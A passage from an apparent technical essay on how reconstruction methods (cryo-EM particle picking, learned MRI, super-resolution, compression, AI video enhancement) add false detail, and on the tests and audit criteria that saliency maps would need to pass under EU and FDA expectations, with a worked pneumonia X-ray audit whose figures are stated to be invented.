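Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski (2013) presented experiments supporting their approach in *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs*. They took 200 simulated photographs of pure noise, picked 4,485 "particles" that matched the HIV protein, and averaged them. The average closely resembled the HIV protein, as the critics had warned. They then aligned the same patches by maximum likelihood, which weighs many possible alignments instead of keeping only the best one.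 The false protein faded, even when they used it as the starting image. They got the same result with photographs of real ice containing no protein.

In another test, Mao and colleagues hid a simulated influenza protein in noise and deliberately picked particles with the HIV template. At signal-to-noise ratios of 0.002 and above, the second method recovered the influenza protein. At lower ratios it sometimes returned a blank but never returned the HIV template. They concluded that a clear structure after the second step is strong evidence of a real signal.

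These tests show that an independent second step can remove the bias introduced by picking, but not that the disputed photographs contained the protein. The tests used identical simulated particles and ideal noise, and they stopped at two-dimensional averages. Building a three-dimensional map creates further opportunities for noise to be fitted to a reference.

In October 2013, three papers from other groups reported similar structures with three helices where Mao and colleagues had found a cavity. Grant's *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* reported calls for a retraction. Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) reported that it was still unclear whether the results differed because of the limits of the technique, the way researchers had engineered the molecules for imaging, or something else. One of the rival structures had an antibody attached, according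 to the abstract on Proteopedia.

Tests on the original images provide stronger evidence. Heymann (2015), in *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions*, proposed aligning the real images and an equal number of noise images to the finished map. Real particles should give a better reconstruction than noise. They clearly did for two other structures, the blood protein of a snail-like animal and the shell of a virus. The HIV images gave almost the same results as noise, except when fewer than 100 images were used. Heymann suspected that the gap there came from a difference between real and simulated noise.

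The noise even reproduced the claimed resolution. Researchers usually measure resolution by Fourier shell correlation (FSC), which compares two maps, each made from half of the images, to find the finest detail on which they agree. Two maps made from noise will agree if both reproduce the same template. Heymann therefore realigned the HIV images using only detail coarser than 20 ångströms. If the images contained the protein, finer detail should then have emerged on its own, but the resolution stopped at 18 ångströms.

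Vargas, Otón and colleagues (2016), in *Particle alignment reliability in single particle electron cryomicroscopy*, reached a similar result by a different method. They checked whether the orientations in which a map best matched each image were close together, as they should be for a real particle, or scattered. The rival map with the antibody scored 0.98 on its own images and Mao's map scored 0.23, on a scale where 1 means precise alignment and values below 0.75 count as unreliable. They call their test necessary but not sufficient, and the result depends on their alignment program. Together with Heymann's comparison, the result is still strong evidence that the images could not support the published detail.

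A noise baseline would have raised the alarm before publication. Another check was also available by the end of 2013. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, replaced the fine detail in the images with noise and repeated the whole reconstruction. Any agreement that remains at those frequencies must come from the processing. If $F$ is the ordinary FSC and $F_n$ the value after the substitution, the corrected value is

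$$F_{\text{true}} = \frac{F - F_n}{1 - F_n}$$

If noise alone gives an agreement of 0.5, an apparent agreement of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2. Chen and colleagues observed that researchers were reluctant to use the two main safeguards against overfitting because these lowered the estimated resolution. Structural biologists thus faced a selection pressure much like the one on saliency maps.

### Learned reconstruction of MRI scans

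In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers choose the template, and others can see what they chose. A trained network's assumptions are harder to inspect because the network learned them from thousands of earlier images.

An MRI scanner measures the waves that add up to an image, and a full set of measurements takes time. A faster scan skips most of them, and software estimates the rest. Suppose, as a simplification, that a fast scan measures only the totals of neighbouring pairs of pixels. The rows

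5, 5, 9, 1

5, 5, 5, 5

both give totals of 10 and 10. A network trained on smooth tissue will probably return the second row, even if the first is true and the 9 is a small tumour. A network trained on images with many bright spots could make the opposite mistake. Both answers agree perfectly with the measurements, so checking the result against the measurements can't reveal the error.

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) argues that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods. In its experiments, tiny disturbances caused large artifacts, small added details such as letters disappeared or blurred, and some networks did worse when given more measurements. The disturbances came from a search for the worst case, so they don't show how often a scanner would cause such artifacts by chance. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel found in 2021 that older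 methods without a trained network were also vulnerable to such disturbances, so the problem is not unique to deep learning.

Some entries in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements, added false detail, although no one was looking for it. One added a nonexistent blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. Another added a bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft, and a third added a false fold or vessel. The organisers could identify these errors because they kept the complete scans. A hospital that takes fewer measurements to save time has no complete scan for comparison. Developers can look for such failures beforehand by adding small abnormalities of known shape to complete scans, discarding most of the measurements and checking how the network reconstructs the abnormalities.

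### Error maps in super-resolution microscopy

Light microscopes can't normally separate objects closer than about 200 to 250 nanometres. Some super-resolution methods get past this limit by making fluorescent molecules blink. Software finds the flashes across thousands of frames and draws a point at the estimated centre of each one. If two neighbouring molecules light up at once, the software may treat them as one and put a point between them, where there is no molecule, so two parallel filaments can appear as a single sharp one.

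Culley and colleagues introduced a check for such errors in 2018. They blurred the super-resolution image back to the resolution of an ordinary microscope, adjusted its brightness, and subtracted it from an ordinary image of the same specimen. In symbols, the error map is

$$E = \big|\, W - (\alpha\, (S * k) + \beta)\,\big|$$

where $W$ is the ordinary image, $S$ is the super-resolution image, $k$ is the blur, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ adjust the brightness.

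Take two true filaments that the software has merged, and let the blur be an average over three pixels, with no brightness adjustment.

| | Sharp image | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| True filaments | 0, 6, 0, 6, 0 | 2, 2, 4, 2, 2 |
| Merged filament | 0, 0, 12, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 |
| Error map | | 2, 2, 0, 2, 2 |

The error map is bright around the false filament and zero at the filament itself, so it can show that a neighbourhood is unreliable but not which pixels are wrong.

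The check also misses any error that blurring removes. If the ordinary microscope recorded only the totals of neighbouring pairs, as in the MRI example, a reconstruction showing 9, 1 instead of the true 5, 5 would produce no error, because both pairs total 10. Error maps work well for detecting missing or misplaced structures large enough for the ordinary microscope to register. Checking finer detail requires separate evidence, such as a specimen with a known pattern or a different kind of microscope.

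### Scanners that swapped digits

False detail can appear without a neural network or noise. In 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox office machine and found that the machine had changed the printed areas of some rooms. Three rooms with different areas were all labelled 14.13 square metres in the scan. On other pages, the machine had changed 6s to 8s.

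The cause was a compression method that saves space by storing one copy of marks that look alike and reusing it across the page. When the method matched a small 6 with an 8, it used the stored 8 in both places. The substituted digits were perfectly sharp. Ordinary compression would have blurred the small digits, which might have led a reader to check the original.

People noticed the error only because a large room had a smaller stated area than its neighbour. The same kind of error in a column of prices might have gone unnoticed. Xerox first pointed to a warning about its lower-quality setting, but Kriesel showed that the errors also occurred at higher settings, and the company issued a software patch. Xerox could have found the fault before sale with a simple test, by scanning pages of random digits at several sizes and comparing every digit with the original file.

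### An enhanced video in a murder trial

In *State v. Puloka*, a criminal case in Washington state, the two sides disputed the use of a video sharpened with an AI tool from Topaz Labs. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges after a 2021 shooting, which a bystander had filmed on a phone. The original video, about ten seconds long, was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The defence, which argued self-defence, also wanted to show the jury the sharpened version. The prosecution's expert witness said that no forensic video expert had reviewed the tool's method.

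Casebriefs' account of *State v. Puloka* shows that the two sides' experts valued different things in an image. The defence expert, an experienced videographer with no forensic training, said the tool sharpened blocky footage and smoothed its edges. He did not know what videos the tool had learned from or whether it used generative AI. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the tool had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the original frames contained, removed artifacts, and changed the shapes and colours of objects. The tool's method was secret, so other analysts could not evaluate it.

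Any enlargement has to fill in new pixels. Forensic analysts accept nearest-neighbour and bilinear enlargement. Both methods use published formulas and only nearby pixels, so another analyst can reproduce the result. Bilinear blending can still make Grad-CAM maps look more detailed than they are. Nearest-neighbour enlargement, which only copies existing pixels, is the preferred method for small objects in the forensic guidance cited in court.

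In March 2024, the judge excluded the enhanced video. In the ruling, quoted by Gizmodo, the judge objected to "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Washington courts ask whether the relevant experts generally accept a new technique. According to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, the tool was popular in cinematography, but the judge held that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it.

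The court had expert testimony that objects had changed, but no reliable way to judge which changes mattered. The ruling doesn't establish that the enhanced video misrepresented who did what, and it is weaker evidence of false detail than the brain scans, where the organisers could point to a vessel that did not exist. Someone could have tested the tool by filming a similar scene with a good camera, reducing the quality to match the phone video, enhancing the result, and comparing it with the original. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* describes later guidance that tells judges to ask whether AI applications are authentic and reliable.

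### How far the likeness to saliency maps goes

In each case, an assumption about how the image should look supplied what the data left open. The assumption was a portrait, a protein, a collection of earlier brain scans or a stored digit. Reconstruction software often makes it explicit by choosing the image that minimises

$$\lVert Ax - y \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

where $y$ is the data, $A$ turns a candidate image $x$ into the measurements it would produce, and $R$ penalises images that look unlikely. If several images fit the data equally well, $R$ alone decides between them. Sharpness then says little about how much the data contributed.

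Some saliency methods work like particle-picking software that averages only the patches of noise that match a template. Guided Backpropagation redraws a photograph because it adds up only filters that match a patch of it. When Kazmierczak and colleagues weighted masks entirely by predicted human ratings, human taste was the template for the pictures that appeared.

Not every method that cleans a saliency map resembles these cases. SmoothGrad averages many gradients without first aligning them to an expected picture, so averaging alone can't produce a template. The specks it removes also aren't measurement noise, because a program can calculate a network's gradient exactly. Unlike a fast MRI scan, the gradient has no missing measurements. It is still uncertain whether the gradient answers the user's question.

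A network with random weights is a less conclusive baseline than pure noise. Any protein that emerges from pure noise is false, because the noise contains none. But a network with random weights still receives the photograph, and Yona and Greenfeld showed that a correct map of such a network may highlight the same object as a map of a trained one.

The largest difference from saliency maps is that investigators could check these images against independent evidence. The building plan still existed on paper, the challenge organisers had complete brain scans, and other laboratories could image the HIV protein again. A saliency map cannot be checked this way because there is no complete, independent record of how a network reached its output. Networks with planted features come closest, but they show how a method performs on those networks, not necessarily on the one in use.

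In one respect, saliency maps are easier to check than the structural biologists' images of proteins. Anyone with access to a network can change part of an image, run the network again and measure the effect, thousands of times if necessary. Heymann had to work with the images that Mao's group had released and could not take more of the frozen proteins.

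## What should a safety audit require before accepting a saliency map?

An auditor who can rerun a network as often as necessary can require much more of a saliency map than that it look convincing. The main EU and US rules and guidance of 2025 and 2026 do not specify how to test saliency maps.

### What regulators ask of explanations

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems, for example in employment or credit, to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the article as requiring "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), this right has applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not require organisations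 to trace a decision to individual components of the system. An organisation can therefore probably comply without a saliency map.

Even an accurate map may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Edwards and Veale's 2017 argument that an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person affected can't use it to contest or correct the decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in pointing out that EU data-protection law requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions.

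Article 13 will separately require suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and credit. For AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, one reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still writing them. The duties to keep logs and technical documentation are also delayed, so people can already ask for an explanation, but suppliers don't yet have to keep the records that might support one.

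The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, warns that poorly designed or unvalidated visual explanations could "significantly mislead users". The FDA recommends "appropriate testing" of such explanations, but this passage doesn't name a particular test.

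The FDA's draft guidance gives more specific advice on testing a device's medical performance, and most of it would suit saliency maps. The FDA wants companies to fix the study plan in advance, keep assessors from seeing the right answers, and make no adjustments once the results are in. It generally does not accept an average result on its own, because the average ignores statistical uncertainty. A company can compare the lower end of a confidence interval with a goal set beforehand. The guidance would not be binding even in its final form. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

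### Existing checklists

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and their colleagues at the FDA proposed a more detailed scheme, a scorecard for explanations in medical devices. It covers consistency (whether similar images get similar maps), plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness to doctors. They tested the first three on artificial mammograms in which they knew the position of every lesion. When they changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, the maps changed noticeably, although the lesion detector's accuracy stayed stable.

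Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity, and this order is a problem for a safety audit. They describe a flawed classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the background of the image. A faithful map of that classifier would be implausible, so an auditor using the scorecard could reject the map that reveals the fault before testing its fidelity.

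Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item reporting checklist in July 2026. The first three items specify which output the map explains, what counts as a feature and how the display changes the scores, and which baseline the method uses. The next four cover the method, including how it treats missing features, its mathematical guarantees and its random seeds. Under the last three, which cover evidence, researchers should report at least one randomisation test, one faithfulness score and one stability score, and any known failures that may apply.

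A completed checklist can still leave readers unable to judge a map. One of Sarpong and Commey's two sample reports gives an insertion score of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 but doesn't give the score for a random pixel order. A random order scored 0.605 in Ahmed and Syfullah's sign-language study, so 0.74 could be only a modest improvement on chance.

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond Faithfulness* that faithfulness is not a productive goal because every saliency map leaves something out. Their "saliency cards" instead describe a method by nine properties, such as its dependence on settings and its sensitivity to the model, and users decide which to give up. For example, they would accept Guided Backpropagation for comparing different images, although it is not sensitive to the model. That may be reasonable for exploring data, but an auditor who wants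 to know why a network chose a class needs a method that depends on the network.

Günther and colleagues have the supplier write an "explanation card" stating which conclusions an explanation supports. Their cards cover tabular data, such as loan applications. According to one card, a rejected applicant would be approved after saving 100 Deutschmarks, but only if the applicant does not open a checking account. A supplier could write a similar card for a saliency map, stating the largest image change whose effect can be predicted from the map.

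These schemes improve reporting, but they don't specify when an auditor should reject a map. Lago and colleagues explicitly leave pass marks to each application, and Sarpong and Commey's checklist has none.

### Nine proposed criteria

The following criteria are a proposal, not an existing standard. A pass applies only to the network, method and kind of image the auditors tested.

1. State the claim that the map has to support. "This network does not use the hospital's label to diagnose pneumonia" is a claim that a test can contradict, while "this map explains the network" is too vague to test. The claim also limits the choice of method. Boggust and colleagues point out that fractures often appear as black lines on an X-ray, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would give them no importance.

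2. Fix the method, settings and pass marks before anyone sees the audited images. Settings that researchers chose by eye, such as SmoothGrad's noise level, can greatly alter the maps. Developers can still tune a method on other images. Testing many variants and keeping the best also makes a lucky pass more likely. A variant that finds 90% of planted features has only a 4% chance of finding 30 out of 30, but if 20 unrelated variants of that quality take the test, the chance that at least one does so is 58%.

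3. Archive the signed scores, the code and every processing step, along with the network, the image, the chosen class and any random seed. Without these, nobody can check what the method or the display step removed.

4. Process the controls in exactly the same way as the audited map. Separate brightness scales can hide a real difference between maps, as they do with Integrated Gradients.

5. Show each map beside one from a fully randomised copy of the network and one from an edge detector. Guided Backpropagation's X-ray maps would have failed this comparison. Some similarity can be correct, but structure that also appears in the controls can't count as evidence of what the network learned. If the claim concerns one class, auditors should add a map for another class, since Sixt and colleagues found several methods whose maps hardly changed with the class.

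6. Plant features in training images, and count both misses and false alarms. Auditors can train one copy of the network to rely on a cue and another on images where the same cue says nothing about the label. They then remove the cue to confirm that only the first copy responds. An edge detector would highlight a sharp cue every time, so it would have no misses with the first copy but a false alarm on every image with the second. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) likewise counts freedom from both kinds of error as part of faithfulness.

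7. Compare removal tests with random and simple baselines, using patches of the same size and at least two ways of filling the gaps. The simple baselines should include an edge detector and a blob in the middle of the image, because Stassin and colleagues found that no faithfulness score reliably put such useless maps last. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, scores its maps against chance. This matters because if a lesion covers 4% of an image, a pixel picked at random will fall inside it 4% of the time. The audit also tests whether the classifier relies on the lesion at all, since a faithful map should not highlight a lesion that the classifier ignored.

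8. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings and report how often the answer to the claim changes. Individual pixels can vary without affecting the answer. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that stability does not belong to the model alone, so auditors need to repeat this check when either the model or the method changes.

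9. Report how much of the attribution a viewer can see. If $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, the visible share is

$$V = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{visible}} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues' fireboat map showed how small this share can be. A low cap can push $V$ close to 1 by making weak scores as bright as strong ones, so auditors also need to report the cap.

Appearance can then be used to choose among the variants that pass. If crisper maps tend to be less faithful, choosing the crispest of these still loses some faithfulness, but the pass marks limit the loss, and doctors get a map that is easier to read.

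### A worked audit

A safety audit might cover a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Technicians place a small metal marker on each X-ray to show which side is left. One hospital uses its own style of marker and treats more pneumonia than the others, so the network may have learned to recognise that marker. The auditors want to support the claim that the saliency map will highlight the marker if it raises the pneumonia score.

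The auditors retrain two copies of the network, one that relies on the marker and one that ignores it, and test each on X-rays of 30 patients. They divide each saliency map into 196 patches and count the marker as flagged if its patch is among the five with the highest scores. A random map would flag it about 2.6% of the time. The results in the table are invented.

| Test | Result | One-sided 95% bound | Pass mark |
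|---|---|---|---|
| Marker flagged when the network uses it | 30 of 30 | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Marker flagged when the network ignores it | 2 of 30 | at most 20% | at most 20% |
| Same answer at all three settings | 58 of 60 | at least 89% | at least 85% |
| Reviewer picks the trained network's map | 15 of 20 | at least 54% | above 50% |
| Deletion score, improvement on best baseline | 0.04 | at least 0.017 | above 0 |
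| Attribution visible in the display | 64% | not applicable | at least 50% |

Thirty successes out of thirty do not show that the method always finds the marker. If its true detection rate is $p$, it finds all 30 with probability $p^{30}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p = 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.905$$

A method with a detection rate below about 90% would have less than a 5% chance of such a result. A single miss would have reduced the lower bound on the detection rate to 85%, and the method would have failed.

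This calculation assumes 30 independent trials. The FDA warns that ignoring repeated measurements of the same patient can make confidence intervals too narrow. If the 30 X-rays came from 10 patients, and X-rays of the same patient always gave the same result, the audit would contain only 10 independent trials and the bound would be 74%.

An overall result can also hide a weakness in one group. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* checks whether maps locate comparable cancers equally well in dense and less dense breasts, because dense tissue makes an image harder to read. In the pneumonia audit, if 5 of the 30 patients were children, success on all five would show only that the method finds the marker in at least 55% of children's X-rays, so a claim about children would need a larger sample.

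For the fourth test, a reviewer sees 20 pairs of maps, each pair made from a different X-ray. One map in each pair comes from the trained network and the other from a randomised copy, in random order and on the same brightness scale. The reviewer has to say which is which. The chance of getting at least 15 right by guessing is

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021$$

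The reviewer probably saw a difference, but not necessarily in every pair, because someone who recognised the trained network's map in half of the pairs and guessed the rest would also get 15 right on average. Auditors should let reviewers study labelled practice pairs first. Otherwise, reviewers may pick the map that best matches the signs of pneumonia and get the answer wrong when the trained network relies on something else.

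The reviewer's success shows that the maps visibly depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that the maps are right, because the reviewer might only have noticed that the trained network's maps are smoother.

The planted-marker result is more relevant to the claim but doesn't prove it either. The markers were small, bright and easy to locate, so the result gives little evidence about how the method handles a faint difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners. The auditors also got this result from retrained copies of the network, and the method may behave differently on the original.

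The deletion test does use the original network. On 200 X-rays, the map's deletion score beat the best simple baseline's by an average of 0.04. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 across X-rays, its standard error is $0.20/\sqrt{200} = 0.014$, and the lower bound is 0.017. With only 50 X-rays, the same average difference would not have passed.

### Objections to the criteria

Planted cues may be easier to find than real ones. Auditors can reduce this problem by including faint cues, cues spread over the whole image, and cues that match the label only part of the time. They should report the detection rate for each kind and limit their claims about the method to the kinds it found. Failures on easy cues are still informative, because a method that misses a bright marker is unlikely to find a faint one.

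The pass marks and the 95% confidence level are partly arbitrary. Auditors can choose better ones by working out what errors would mean in use. Suppose the marker influences the network on 50 out of 1,000 X-rays, and the method barely passes, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. It would flag 45 of the 50, but also 190 of the other 950. Only 19% of the flags would be correct, so a flag would justify investigation but wouldn't prove that the marker had influenced the network. Of the 765 X-rays without a flag, the marker would have influenced only 5. These pass marks may therefore suit an auditor who wants to rule out the marker's influence, but one who wants to prove it would need far fewer false alarms. Publishing the raw counts lets readers apply their own standard.

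Strict tests could also reject every method, sometimes because the sample is too small. With 30 trials, a method must find all 30 planted markers to show a detection rate of at least 90%, and a method that truly finds 95% of markers has only a 21% chance of doing so. With 200 trials, the same method could miss up to 12 markers and still meet the 90% standard, and it would pass about 80% of the time.

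More seriously, some requirements cannot be met together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. Suppose two pixels always have the same value. One network learns to use the first, and another, trained from a different random start, learns to use the second. Both networks give the same answers on every real image, but a faithful ranking has to change from one network to the other, so it cannot be stable.

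The proposed criteria avoid this conflict by requiring stability only across the method's settings for a single trained network. Making claims about regions rather than individual pixels also helps, since the two networks may use the same region. Even then, reasonable methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise checking whether the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and have enough samples before treating the difference as a real disagreement.

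Running the full set of tests takes a lot of work, mainly because the planted-feature trials require suitable training data and retraining the network. The other tests are much quicker. A randomised copy needs no training, and a removal test that compares four pixel orders on 200 images in 20 steps requires 16,000 runs of the network, which take minutes on modern hardware for an ordinary image classifier. Auditors can run the quicker tests first and retrain only for the methods that pass them. The amount of testing should also depend on the stakes. A company that offers a map as evidence that a medical device is safe needs a formal audit, but a developer who uses one to look for ideas doesn't.

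A dishonest supplier can also manipulate explanations while barely changing the network's predictions. These tests may not detect the manipulation because they are meant to catch unintentional errors.

### When no method passes

If every method fails, these maps can't support the claim, but that doesn't show that the claim is false or that the network is unsafe. Choosing the crispest of the failed maps, or the one that came closest to passing, would bring back the selection pressure that the criteria are meant to prevent.

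A map that fails for one claim may still pass for a narrower one. For example, a Grad-CAM map with a grid of 14 by 14 cells might reliably show which lung influenced the network but not which texture within that lung. Auditors can accept the map for the first claim and reject it for the second, provided they test the first on new images. If they reuse the images that suggested the claim, they are again choosing whatever happened to work.

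When auditors already suspect a cue, a direct experiment is usually better than a saliency map. They can erase the marker from several hundred X-rays, or swap it for another hospital's marker, and measure how much the pneumonia score changes. They also need to make the same edits to an empty corner, in case the network reacts to the editing itself. Saliency maps are mainly useful for finding cues that nobody suspected. Auditors can use even a map that failed the audit for this, as long as they then test the cue directly and don't treat the map as evidence.

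Suppliers should not show rejected maps to doctors as explanations. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which people reading medical images did worse when researchers gave them deliberately incorrect computer marks. A misleading saliency map could do similar harm, especially if it looks precise.

If neither maps nor direct experiments support a claim that the safety case depends on, the organisation has to find other evidence, restrict the network to uses that don't depend on the claim, or not use the network. An organisation with a duty under Article 86 would still have to explain its decisions, but it could do so by describing the factors whose influence it has tested directly. This may also give the affected person something specific to contest.
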